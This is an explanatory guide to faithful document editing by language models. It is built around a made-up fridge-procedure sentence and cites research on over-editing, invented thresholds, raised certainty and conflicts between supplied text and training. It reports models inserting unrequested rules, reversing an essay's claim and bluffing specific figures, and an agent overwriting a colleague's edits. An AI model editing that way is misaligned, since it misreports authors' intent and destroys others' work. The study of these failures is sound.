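# How to keep language models faithful to the source when they edit documents

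## What counts as a faithful edit

A large language model is a program that generates text. Over a billion people use such models, most often for help with writing, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026). Much of that help is editing. A person gives the model an existing text (the source document) and an instruction about what to change (the edit request), and gets a new version back. The new version often contains changes nobody asked for, such as an added figure or a recommendation turned into a rule.

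Language models make unfaithful edits partly because they usually regenerate the whole document, where a person would change only the wrong words. The model can introduce a change at any token, even in sentences nobody wanted to edit. *Copy-as-Decode* (Liu, 2026) measured how much of this regenerated text could have been copied instead. Across 482 edits to short documents and code, between 74 and 98 percent of the tokens in the correct result, depending on the test set, were in whole lines that a program could have copied from the input. Other output formats, such as search-and-replace, require less regeneration when the edit is small, as *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (2026) explains for software.

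Take a made-up example, to which later sections will return. A workplace handbook contains this sentence:

> Staff should check the fridge temperature regularly and report readings outside the safe range promptly.

Someone asks a model to "make this clearer", and the model returns:

> Staff **must** check the fridge temperature **twice daily** **with a calibrated digital thermometer** and report readings outside **2–8 °C** **within 30 minutes**.

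The handbook's author wrote none of the five things in bold, and nothing in the sentence or the request implies them. The edit is a success in one sense, since a new member of staff would know exactly what to do.

### Four separate questions

It helps to ask separately whether the model carried out the request, whether it kept everything the request left alone, whether each change of content has support, and whether the result is true. An edit can do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

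Software shows most cleanly how a model can carry out a request and still fail to keep the rest, because tests settle whether a repair works. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 working Python functions, so that they knew the smallest possible repair in advance. One of their examples needs a change to a single line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including checks on the input and handling for missing values. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix. They call this over-editing, and they measure it by subtraction:

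excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Here C is the broken code, G is the known repair, and M is the model's output. The distance d between two texts is the number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, divided by the token count of the longer text. A result above zero means the model changed more than the known repair does.

The smallest sufficient edit is rarely known for prose. Nobody can specify the smallest edit that makes a sentence "clearer", for example, so over-editing in documents needs a looser definition, such as changing more than the edit request requires, whether or not the extra changes are errors. Even in code, a large change suggests over-editing but doesn't prove it. When Zhu and colleagues audited 100 unusually large repairs, they found unnecessary edits in 82.3 percent of the cases they could decide. The rest of those cases were legitimate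 alternative fixes.

Documents can lose content in ways that a check of the requested change will miss. *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent (a model that reads and writes files by itself) asked to retitle a paper. After the agent reads the file, a colleague rewrites one of the sections, and the agent then saves its older copy over the colleague's version. The title is right and the file compiles, but the colleague's work is lost. *WordInferBench* (2026), a test of agents that edit Word files, therefore gives separate scores for making the requested change and for preserving everything else.

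A faithful edit also updates the parts of the document that depend on the requested change. If the handbook's author asks for hourly checks, a later mention of "the daily check" has to change too, and the request justifies that change even though it doesn't mention it. Models are also unreliable at this. *EditPropBench* (2026) changes a fact in a scientific manuscript and tests whether systems update the claims that depend on it. The best system missed roughly 30 percent of the harder cases, where the dependence is implicit or freely worded.

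A change of content is supported when it is warranted by the source document, the edit request, or other text that the person gave the model to draw on (supplied material). Any other change of content is an unsupported edit. Pure rewording needs no support because it doesn't change the content. *Beyond the Chat* (2023) describes an early editing tool that asks the model to mark whether each edit it suggests adds new information, so that the writer can check the edit before accepting it.

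A faithful edit carries out the request, leaves the rest unchanged, and makes no unsupported changes. A model can over-edit without making unsupported changes, for example by splitting the fridge sentence into four bullet points with the same content. Changing "should" to "must" is unsupported, even though it alters only one word.

### True and still unsupported

That definition intentionally does not require truth. The distinction between being faithful to a document and being correct about the world comes from research on automatic summaries, in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). One of their systems summarised a news article about a candidate for mayor of London and dated the election to 2016, which was correct but not in the article. In a starker example from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a document states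 that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. When a user asks where they took place according to the document, the model answers Paris.

How much unsupported content is true depends on the system and on who judges it. Maynez and colleagues judged that over 90 percent of the material their summarisers added from outside the article was wrong. A year later, *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) found that much unsupported content was correct. Those systems are old now, and the handbook's author couldn't use either result to decide whether to believe "2–8 °C".

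Whether the model's temperature range is right depends on what is in the fridge, which the original sentence doesn't mention. NHS England's *Cold Chain Management and Best Practice Toolkit* (2026) gives +2 °C to +8 °C as the range for almost all vaccines used in the UK, so the model's figure is right for a clinic. It is the wrong standard for a café. The British government's guide *Food hygiene for businesses* requires chilled food to be at 8 °C or below in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and advises setting the fridge to 5 °C or below. Bromley Council wants the air in a general food fridge between 1 °C and 4 °C. A café fridge reading 1 °C would meet Bromley's standard, but staff following the edited handbook would have to report it within half an hour.

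"Twice daily" is no better supported. Bromley tells food businesses to check at least twice a day, while Sandwell Council's *Temperature control* recommends at least once. For vaccine fridges, Wessex LMCs' *Recording Vaccine Fridge Temperatures* advises checking at least daily and preferably twice. All of these are defensible, so the frequency is for whoever runs the fridge to decide. The author may also have been vague deliberately, since the Food Standards Agency's *Chilling food correctly in your business* tells businesses to check "regularly".

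Real policies do contain numbers close to the one in "within 30 minutes", but they can mean something else. NHS England's *East Cold Chain Policy* (2026) has a procedure for fridges that have been too warm or too cold for more than 20 minutes. The 20 minutes is not a deadline for reporting.

### Kinds of unsupported edit

Researchers who study text simplification have classified such errors for some years. *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (2022) uses three classes: information inserted, deleted or substituted. *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor, 2025) uses finer ones. In overspecification, which closely matches the fridge example, the simplified text replaces a concept with a narrower one, and the claim no longer matches the source. Ten annotators made 2,659 judgments of sentences that models had simplified from scientific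 abstracts. They marked lost content in 19.6 percent, out-of-scope additions in 15.7 percent and overspecification in 5.1 percent. These percentages are rough because the annotators agreed poorly with one another on these classes. Simplifying also gives a model more reason to cut than most edit requests do.

Someone checking an edited document needs to distinguish only four kinds of unfaithful change. One kind is additions, which are content that the source lacks. In procedures and policies, additions tend to be thresholds, methods, deadlines, or criteria for when something counts, such as a rule that bad readings need reporting only when two occur in a row.

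Changed commitments are edits that keep a sentence's subject but alter what its author commits to. A commitment has a strength (may or must), a frequency (often or always) and a precision (roughly or exactly). Hedges such as "may" and "suggests" are part of it. According to *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), scientific writing conveys findings together with the author's commitment to them. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a radiology report that offered chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for an X-ray finding. A small model's paraphrase presented it as the explanation.

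The same researchers had five models rewrite single sentences and used a sixth to judge which version sounded more certain. Certainty shifted in 37.5 to 64 percent of plain paraphrases of scientific findings, and in up to 75 percent when the models were asked for newspaper style. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it, and in medical text the increases compounded with repeated paraphrasing. People agree only weakly about how certain a sentence sounds, though the judging model matched the average human opinion better than a typical individual did. The direction of the effect is therefore probably more reliable than the exact rates.

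An edit alters a fact when it replaces something in the source with something incompatible. This can happen even when the request is only for grammar corrections. Abdulhai and colleagues give an example from a student essay on self-driving cars. The student wrote that the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons", but in the model's version the drawbacks "do not outweigh the benefits". The model reversed the claim and also removed a "perhaps" from the student's conclusion.

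Deletions remove a condition, an exception or a reason. If the words "outside the safe range" were cut from the fridge sentence, staff would have to report every reading. Deletions are easy to overlook in a clean copy because nothing shows where words were removed.

The five changes in the fridge sentence are additions or changed commitments, and three are both. Each of those three adds a figure and turns the author's loose commitment into an exact one.

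| Source document | Model's version | Kind of unsupported edit |
|---|---|---|
| should | must | Changed commitment: a recommendation becomes a duty |
| regularly | twice daily | Added frequency, and a more exact commitment |
| (no counterpart) | with a calibrated digital thermometer | Added method |
| the safe range | 2–8 °C | Added threshold, and a more exact commitment |
| promptly | within 30 minutes | Added deadline, and a more exact commitment |

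### Editing, summarising and drafting

Maynez and colleagues argued that a summary may add background knowledge that is not in the source if the result is better and still factual. That is reasonable for summaries, since summarisers are expected to use their own words, and a request for a fresh draft asks for new content. But an edited document is still its author's document. If a model editing a staff handbook adds a 30-minute deadline for reporting, an employee who reports after 40 minutes has broken a rule that nobody at the company chose.

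Professional editors work under a similar restriction. Editors Canada's *Professional Editorial Standards 2024* tells editors who are improving a sentence to "change only what is required", and to make all changes without altering the intended meaning. It treats rewriting as a separate job. The Australian Government Style Manual's *Editing and proofreading* excludes fact-checking and writing significant new content from even its heaviest level of editing. Editors Canada does allow some additions. A structural editor may fill gaps in content, and a copy editor may "query or supply" missing elements. Because the permitted changes depend on the kind of edit, both organisations want editors to settle the scope before they start.

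People seldom tell a language model what counts as a faithful edit. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) records requests such as "Make this sentence better" and a request to make a longer passage "more concrete and stronger". *Edit Recommendation* (2026), which breaks edit requests down into what they actually demand, strictly interprets "more concrete" as a request for a more concrete answer, but not for the name of a project to be added. On that reading, "make this clearer" does not permit a model to add a new detail such as a thermometer.

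The strict line seems right, but an editor can only make a vague sentence so concrete without new facts. If the source doesn't have them, the editor must either invent them or ask. Models may also interpret the request differently than the person intended. Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, found that when Llama 3 8B, a small and by now old model, edited text to be "humorous", the result was more demeaning every time. Chen and colleagues point out that spelling out the scope has risks too, since a permission that is too broad lets stray changes through and one that is too narrow blocks the edit the person wanted.

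### A faithful version of the fridge sentence

Here is an edit that stays within the source:

> Staff should check the fridge temperature regularly. If a reading is outside the safe range, they should report it promptly.

With it go questions for the author:

- What does the fridge hold, and what range counts as safe? (For most vaccines in the UK it is +2 °C to +8 °C.)
- How often should staff check?
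- How quickly should they report a bad reading, and to whom?
- Is this a requirement or a recommendation?
- Do staff need a particular thermometer, or will the fridge's own display do?

Most of what is unclear in the original sentence is in "regularly", "safe range" and "promptly", and rearranging the words won't fix those. The author might still complain of asking for a clearer sentence and getting back a barely altered one with five questions. That complaint is partly fair, because five questions per sentence would be intolerable across a whole handbook, and Editors Canada tells editors to keep queries to a minimum. An editor who has little of the author's time might ask only about the range and the frequency, and drop the question about the thermometer, which the source never mentioned.

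The model can also use its general knowledge in the questions. As long as the vaccine range stays in a question, it is useful to an author who had forgotten it and harmless to one who runs a café. If the author replies that the fridge holds vaccines and that 2–8 °C is correct, the edit may draw on that reply, and adding "2–8 °C" to the sentence is a supported change.

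## Why models add thresholds, methods and criteria nobody asked for

If a document says to check a fridge "regularly", an editor who doesn't know how often that should be can leave the word alone or ask the author. A language model will often supply a figure instead. There are several possible explanations, but most of the evidence for them comes from related tasks rather than editing, such as drafting requirements, extracting rules from documents and answering questions. Models invent the same sort of detail in those tasks, and the inventions are easier to count.

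### Invented requirements for a robot vehicle

*Trust at Your Own Peril* (Topcu, Husain and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed description of the problem in systems engineering, the discipline that coordinates the design of large, complicated machines. The researchers had language models write passages of the planning documents for Bulldog, a fictional unmanned ground vehicle that detects and neutralises threats such as landmines. Staff at the US Defense Acquisition University invented Bulldog as a teaching case, and a team of systems engineers wrote its documents, so the researchers could compare the models' passages with expert text.

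The researchers divided the expert documents into about 50 passages of one or two paragraphs and wrote a prompt asking for each. Every prompt came with the same background, which described the vehicle and three of its missions and told the model to write as an engineer with over 30 years' experience. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and a version of Claude. More capable models had replaced all three before the study appeared.

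Topcu and colleagues first used a program that scores how closely a set of machine-written texts resembles a set of human ones, from 0 to 1. The scores stayed near zero until the prompts fixed the length of each answer, then rose to between 0.91 and 0.99. Two people independently compared Claude's set, which scored highest, with the experts' passages and checked whether they could trace its content to the prompts. A third person combined their findings into three kinds of failure.

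One of the model's errors was to define requirements too early. Most of the prompts concerned a document that is supposed to say what users need, and engineers work out exact requirements from it later. In over half of the answers to 35 such prompts, the model wrote "shall" statements without any basis for them. One prompt asked for a "very brief" environmental attribute. The experts had written that the vehicle must comply with environmental regulations and treaties. The model wrote that the vehicle shall operate from −20 to +60 °C, and in sandstorms, rain, snow and fog. Nobody had asked for a temperature range, and no standard or analysis supported this one. The model had also guessed that "environmental" meant weather and terrain, which the prompt's wording allowed, and it set a precise threshold based on that guess.

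The model also gave baseless estimates when it was prompted for numbers without anything to calculate them from. It put the price of one vehicle at $383 million, compared with the experts' $0.6 million, and the cost of owning the whole fleet at $25 million, compared with their $3.5 billion. By the model's figures, one vehicle cost about 15 times as much as the fleet. The surrounding sentences looked professional and even specified the fiscal year for the dollars. Topcu and colleagues were concerned that the model gave figures at all instead of warning that it couldn't estimate them.

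The remaining failure was over-specification, where the model added expectations that were broadly relevant but unnecessary for the project. For logistics, the experts measured the share of time that the vehicle is available for use, but the model required it to run for 96 hours without fresh supplies, and ideally for 336. For protecting troops, the experts set a probability of detecting mines, while the model required the vehicle to prevent losses from accidents, natural disasters and disease as well, which no one could test.

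The study has only one expert benchmark, and the close reading covered only one model's answers. It also tested drafting, where a model has to write something even at points where an editor could leave the source unchanged. Many of the prompts included a request for thresholds, so the temperature range is better evidence of unrequested additions than the prices are.

Extraction is closer to editing, because everything in the answer should come from the document. *Extracting Formal Specifications from Documents Using LLMs for Automated Testing* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, which are also old by now, on 37 documents about control software for drones and self-driving cars. The models had to turn every rule about the vehicle's behaviour into a logical formula. Two experts had found 603 such rules. Between 16.6 and 24.3 percent of the formulas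 the models returned were wrong. Those figures include errors of every kind, but Li and colleagues identify fabrication as one of the main problems.

In an example from Li and colleagues, a document explains that a setting called FOLL_BEHAVE controls whether a drone points in the same direction as the vehicle it follows or towards it. The document gives no values for the setting, but the model produced one rule in which 0 means the same direction and another in which 1 means towards the vehicle. In the real software, 1 does make the drone face the vehicle, but 2 makes it point the same way. The first rule was therefore wrong, and the second was correct but had no support in the document. The output format may have contributed, since a formula needs a value where a sentence can omit it. When Li and colleagues had the models pick out the relevant sentences before converting them, the share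 of wrong formulas fell by only two to four percentage points, but each formula came with its source sentence, so a person could check it.

### Habits learned from similar documents

A language model learns to predict text from many documents. Temperature procedures often contain ranges and checking times, and engineering requirements often contain limits and the word "shall". The model might therefore add them to any document of the same type, even if its author didn't include them.

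Topcu and colleagues similarly suggest that the model picks out parts of the prompt, finds similar documents in its training data and takes values from them. They didn't test this, and it can't be literally right, because a model working from its prompt alone generates text from patterns it learned in training and doesn't search the training documents. The weaker claim, that the model uses common patterns to fill in details where a document is vague, is plausible but still a conjecture.

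The invented FOLL_BEHAVE values fit that weaker claim. Zero and one are the usual values for a software setting with two options. If the model had recalled this setting, it would more likely have written 1 and 2. One example proves little, though. A proper test would be to check, in a model with public training data, whether the thresholds it adds are the ones that occur most often in documents of the same type.

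There is a firmer explanation of why such details are often wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare generating a valid statement with the easier job of judging whether a given statement is valid. They prove that after the first stage of training, roughly,

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when judging validity

The exact bound subtracts two terms, which are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday. Nothing about the other 364 dates marks them as wrong, so the model is bad at judging whether a date is correct and must also be bad at generating the correct one. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

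The reporting deadline that a handbook's author has in mind when writing "promptly" is a similar fact, because it may not appear in any training document. On this account, a model that replaces "promptly" with a specific deadline will often choose the wrong one. The account doesn't explain why the model adds a deadline instead of keeping "promptly".

### Scoring and ratings that reward a guess

Kalai and colleagues argue separately that models guess because of how they are tested. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess scores better on average than "I don't know" whenever it has any chance of being right. Of ten influential tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". If developers tune their models to do well on such tests, the models will learn to guess.

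A guess also has to be specific to score points. Kalai and colleagues compare it to the bluff of a student in an exam, who is more likely to write "September 30" than "Sometime in autumn". A model does the same kind of thing when it replaces "promptly" with "within 30 minutes". Kalai and colleagues also point out that this scoring gives no credit for leaving out doubtful details or asking for clarification, which a careful editor would do.

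They propose that tests state a confidence level t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer costs nine points, so a model that is 80 percent sure should say that it doesn't know.

The arithmetic is not in doubt, but the claim about cause is weaker because Kalai and colleagues support it by surveying tests, not by training models under different scoring rules. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) partly fills that gap. It reports that giving models a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models. So rewards do affect how much models guess, but it remains an open question whether today's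 models guess because of the tests their developers care about.

Models also guess even when they have some indication that they shouldn't. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten small open models on questions with no definite answer and on questions whose answer was missing from the supplied text. Before a model writes its first word, it scores every possible opening. They compared the highest-scoring opening for an answer with the highest-scoring opening for a reply like "I don't know". The answer's opening scored at least as high for 27 percent of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11 to 41 percent across models.

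Yet the gap between the two scores distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, so the models contained relevant information that they didn't use reliably. Parts of the network that favour answering act early, while parts that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. A small program trained on the activity of these parts chose correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did. This is good evidence that a model can guess even when its internal activity contains signs that the answer is missing, but it doesn't show what in training made the models favour answering.

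There may be a limit to how much better scoring can help. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. But Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, provided that answer isn't counted as an error. The proof is therefore less discouraging for editing than for answering questions, because an editor can nearly always abstain by leaving the author's word in place.

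The larger problem with applying this research to editing is that an edit request usually isn't a question, and nobody asked the model how often to check the fridge. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are mostly single factual questions, and that their framework leaves out cases where a judgement depends on context the model never received. How often to check the fridge depends on what it contains, which the model wasn't told.

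Human ratings, like test scores, may reward models for adding specifics. After the first stage of training, developers commonly train a model further on people's judgements of which answers are better. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and training passes that preference on to the model. If raters also prefer answers that look complete, they would rate "twice daily" above "regularly". That is plausible, but the paper is a review that asserts the preference for confidence without measuring it, and raters who prefer confident answers to questions may not prefer added detail in edits.

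However, Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which training on human preferences reduced some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The direct test would be to give one model the same edit requests before and after preference training and count the additions.

### Trained knowledge against the supplied text

A model's knowledge from training can also compete with the text it is given, as when the model answered "Paris" even though its document put the Olympics on Mars. Nguyen and colleagues cite work showing that these two sources are handled by different attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information between words.

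This kind of competition explains altered facts better than it explains additions. The handbook mentions only "the safe range" and gives no temperatures for the model to override, so the model can fill the gap from its training without contradicting anything. A reader comparing the two versions finds no conflict, which makes the addition harder to notice.

In the Bulldog study, a model didn't use a relevant figure in its prompt. According to the background in the prompt, the vehicle had to keep a laser on its target for 5 to 10 seconds while an aircraft prepared to attack. When asked for performance limits on sharing data, the experts wrote limits in seconds for sending the target's details and contacting the aircraft. The model wrote distances of 10 and 50 kilometres and didn't mention the aircraft. Its trained knowledge may have overridden the supplied text, or it may have misunderstood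 the question. Topcu and colleagues thought it was repeating a different part of the prompt.

### What "make this clearer" leaves open

A request to make something clearer, better or more professional doesn't specify what would count as an improvement, so the model has to supply its own criteria. For requirements and procedures, the obvious criteria favour additions. Under ISO 29148, an international standard for writing software requirements, each requirement should be verifiable, which ideally means that someone can measure whether a system meets it. By that criterion, "regularly" should be replaced with something like "twice daily". But the standard also calls for excluding unnecessary constraints, which counts against adding details such as a calibrated thermometer. A model that applies only the first criterion will add too much to the document.

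An early study suggests that models can apply the verifiability criterion far too strictly. Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs for the Quality Assurance of Software Requirements*, asked Llama 2 to judge whether 63 requirements for a smart home met the ISO criteria and to suggest improved versions. People with a background in software engineering judged 51 of the requirements verifiable, while the model judged only two verifiable. Llama 2 is a very old model and may have been poor at the task in general, but a model that finds nearly every requirement too vague has a reason to add details to nearly all of them.

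The participants also moved towards the model's view. Across all the criteria, they had independently agreed with about 13 percent of the flaws it reported in this project, but they agreed with 32 percent after reading its explanations. Perhaps the model pointed out flaws they had missed, or a reasonable explanation made acceptable wording look defective. Either way, someone who asks a model whether a sentence is too vague should expect some pressure to conclude that it is.

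Newer models also mistake choices left open on purpose for defects. In *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 whole specifications for 5G mobile networks and asked them to list places where the rules leave behaviour undetermined. Of the 530 problems the models reported, 46 percent were genuine. In another 35 percent, the model reported as a problem something the standard deliberately leaves open, such as an optional field or a decision for the network operator. One model reported a gap in a rule about priority even though it quoted the clause that leaves the matter to the operator.

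Asking a model to find gaps encourages it to report too many, so these rates wouldn't carry over directly to an edit request, but models probably make the same kind of mistake when they edit. An author may write "regularly" so that each site can choose its own schedule, just as the writers of the 5G standard left some details open on purpose, and a model may take the word for an oversight.

More specific questions seem to help. Dang and colleagues also built a system that asks a model about one step of a procedure at a time and tells it what kinds of gap to look for. With GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, 94 percent of the system's findings held up when experts read the specifications or the researchers inspected working software. The two percentages were judged differently, so they aren't directly comparable. When the same models worked on the same material, open-ended prompts led them to repeat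 one complaint far more often, that an optional field might be absent and the standard doesn't say what happens then. A vague request may therefore make learned habits worse, because the model falls back on its most familiar kind of answer.

Vague instructions can't be the whole explanation, however. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models changed the meaning even when people asked only for grammar corrections, and Zhu and colleagues found that models made large rewrites when asked to fix one or two bugs.

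### The causes applied to the fridge sentence

The fridge edit is an invented example, so it can illustrate these causes but can't be evidence for them. No single cause explains all five changes.

The change to "must" looks more like a habit of procedural writing than a guess, and it resembles the "shall" statements in the Bulldog study. The word it replaced was already clear, so the model had no missing value to guess and the argument about test scores doesn't fit. The change also matches the finding by Belem and colleagues that most models raise a sentence's certainty more often than they lower it.

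"Twice daily" and "within 30 minutes" replace the source's vaguer "regularly" and "promptly". A model that treats "make this clearer" as "make this measurable" will replace vague words like these with specifics that are common in similar documents. The 30-minute deadline is the better example of a bluff, since twice-daily checks at least appear in published guidance.

To add "2–8 °C", the model must guess that the fridge holds vaccines, because it doesn't have that context. Like the temperature limits for the Bulldog vehicle, the figure depends on an unstated guess about what the words refer to. Checking the number against a reliable source wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the range the model learned in training is correct for vaccines.

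The calibrated digital thermometer is the hardest addition to explain as an attempt to clarify, because nothing in the sentence would make a reader wonder what equipment to use. It could come from habit or from a learned preference for answers that look complete. If habit is the main cause, a more precise request might remove the two time limits but not the thermometer. Experiments are needed to find out how well restrictions in the prompt work.

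### When added detail is useful

Some of these additions improve documents, and the documents' writers often agree. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions*, Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues (2026) asked 26 software students and professionals to write five requirements each for a new programming tool. GPT-4o then revised all 130 for clarity, completeness and ease of understanding, using information about each participant's background. The participants rated the revisions above their own wording for readability, reasoning and lack of ambiguity. They also rated the revisions as closer to what they had meant, though by a somewhat smaller margin.

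In 43 percent of the 130 revisions, participants reported that the model had introduced something they hadn't stated but considered important. They found factual or logical errors in only seven revisions. The ten more experienced participants found six of those errors, so the others may have missed some. When asked about weaknesses, 17 participants had no complaints, but nine comments mentioned lost meaning, lost focus or drift from the topic.

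The ratings are limited because the participants knew that an AI had written the revisions. The study also doesn't show whether they already had the "important" additions in mind or only found them important after reading them. That distinction may not matter much to an author who can reject bad suggestions. But if professional raters respond as the participants did, preference training would reward additions.

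Added detail can also make a procedure easier to carry out. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, rewrote standard operating procedures from 12 areas of business, including health care and finance, for an AI agent to follow. The new versions used "must", "should" and "may" with fixed meanings. They also named the exact tool for each step, gave thresholds for decisions and explained what to do in unusual cases. With DeepSeek V3.2 as the agent, the task success rate rose from 60.8 to 82.6 percent.

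Part of that gain came from shortcuts, where the agent gave the right answer without following the procedure. If we count only the runs in which it used at least half of the expected tools, success rose from 60.6 to 78.4 percent. The keywords alone made almost no difference in early trials, and neither did adding information about the tools to the original text. The improvement apparently came from the thresholds, the instructions for unusual cases and the matching of tools to steps, all of which count as unsupported content when a model adds them to someone's handbook.

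Schabert and Peters could check those details because the tools existed and each task had a known correct answer. They found and corrected mistakes in the rewritten procedures during trial runs on the same tasks they later used for the evaluation, which may have inflated the result. A model that edits the fridge sentence has no correct answer to test "twice daily" against.

These results are compatible with the complaints about invented requirements. Topcu and colleagues don't object to numbers as such, and the expert documents they used as a benchmark are full of thresholds. Mircea and colleagues let each requirement's author judge the revision. The dispute is often about who may set a number and on what basis, rather than whether a number would be useful. An author can also leave that decision to the model, for example by asking it to choose sensible limits for a vaccine fridge. The limits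 are then requested, though they can still be wrong.

How the model presents an addition also matters. When asked how the Bulldog vehicle should reach the area of operations, the experts wrote that it should fit in standard shipping containers, while the model listed particular aircraft, ships and trucks. Topcu and colleagues thought the list might constrain the design too much for such an early document, but still found it useful because it read more like a suggestion than a requirement.

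## Supplying the source material an edit may draw on

A model that gets only the fridge sentence and a request to make it clearer has to take any temperature it adds from its training. Suppose the author also supplies the handbook and the workplace's storage policy, which includes the line "Staff must keep vaccines between 2 °C and 8 °C". Replacing "the safe range" with "2–8 °C" is now a supported change, and anyone can trace the figure to that line. The other four changes are still unsupported.

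| Model's change | Supported by the policy? | Passage that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| 2–8 °C | Yes | The line on keeping vaccines |
| must | No | A rule that makes the checks compulsory |
| twice daily | No | A schedule for checking |
| with a calibrated digital thermometer | No | A rule about equipment |
| within 30 minutes | No | A deadline for reporting |

The "must" is easy to get wrong because the policy also uses the word. But the policy applies it to keeping vaccines cold, while the handbook sentence is about checking and reporting. The temperature range also depends on which fridge the sentence refers to. If the handbook also covers the staff kitchen fridge, the policy supports 2–8 °C only for the vaccine fridge.

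### Choosing and ranking the documents

A document belongs in the supplied material if the author would accept it as the reason for a change. The current storage policy qualifies. Another clinic's handbook doesn't, however similar it is, because nobody at this workplace agreed to its rules. Each document needs a label with its title, its date and what it covers. If there are several, the author should also rank them, because they may disagree. For the fridge sentence, the instructions could look like this:

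> Edit the handbook section below. Take new facts only from these documents, not from your general knowledge:
>
> A. Storage policy for the vaccine fridge in the treatment room, version 3, March 2026
>
> B. Manufacturer's manual for that fridge, 2024
>
> If A and B disagree, follow A and tell me about the conflict. Before adding each new fact, quote the passage that supports it word for word and give the document's letter. If neither document has the fact, keep the handbook's wording and ask me about it.

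This layout follows from the definition of a supported change, not from an experiment comparing layouts. The ranking should also include the source document. If the handbook gave 1–4 °C and the policy gave 2–8 °C, a request for clarity wouldn't authorise the model to correct the handbook. The model should leave the figure unchanged and report the conflict, unless the author has decided that the policy overrides the handbook.

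Models can't be relied on to report such conflicts by themselves. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave models two passages with conflicting answers to the same question and expected them to present both. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when both answers were plausible, and 66.6 when one of them was far-fetched.

A model given only a short list of documents may miss problems that they don't cover. *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) for Evaluating Regulatory Compliance of Drug Information* compared two reviews of the same clinical trial protocol. GPT-4o, working freely, drew on a range of European, American and international guidance, while a system that looked up its guidance relied on a single American guideline. GPT-4o criticised how the protocol handled multiplicity (testing many outcomes raises the chance of a false positive), and the other system didn't. One protocol can't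 show that the narrower material caused the miss, but the possibility is another reason to let the model use its general knowledge when it asks the author questions.

An author still needs to choose the source documents when the model can search the web. In *HalluHard* (2026), a test with questions about law, research, medicine and coding, web search cut the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0 to 30.2 percent. For GPT-5.2 in thinking mode, the rate fell from 53.8 to 38.2 percent overall, though it rose slightly on legal cases. But the author hasn't approved the pages a search finds, and they could easily include an unsuitable one, such as Bromley's advice for food fridges.

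### When a document contradicts the model's training

A workplace's own rules sometimes differ from most published guidance, and the model has probably learned the published version. In simple cases it will follow the document anyway. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 factual questions, many about who directed or wrote something, each preceded by a sentence giving a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the wrong answer 99.1 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4 percent.

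The models followed the sentence less often if they had already answered from memory before seeing it. Claude then followed it 85.1 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0 percent, and both fell to about 71 percent for the best-known facts. DeepSeek V3 dropped to 53.4 percent. Authors should therefore supply their documents at the start of a fresh conversation. If someone asks the model how cold a fridge should be before supplying a policy with a different figure, the model may stick to its earlier answer.

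Telling the model which source to use has an even larger effect. In another test with 100 questions, Jeripity Venkata instructed five models to answer "Based ONLY on the following document", and all of them did so almost every time. When the models were given the same document but told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6.1 percent of the time and Claude 7.6 percent.

Sun and colleagues also told models to rely only on the passage, but they varied how believable it was and got a less reassuring result. One passage attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party. GPT-5.2 was about 31 points less accurate on implausible passages than on passages that agreed with what it had learned in training, the largest drop among the six models tested. The results may differ because a wrong director's name, as in the first study, is false but plausible. Workplace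 policies are seldom absurd, so the first study is probably the better guide for most edits, but a rule that departs sharply from common practice is riskier.

The exception was extracting a sentence from the passage, where even implausible contradictions made little difference. This is a good reason to make the model copy the supporting passage before it edits, and a quotation is also easy to check. Sun and colleagues also found that repeating a passage several times made models follow it more closely, though this is hardly practical for a long policy.

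### When the documents don't contain the answer

In all of these tests, the document contained an answer. Models are much less reliable when the documents don't address the point, which is where unsupported additions mostly arise.

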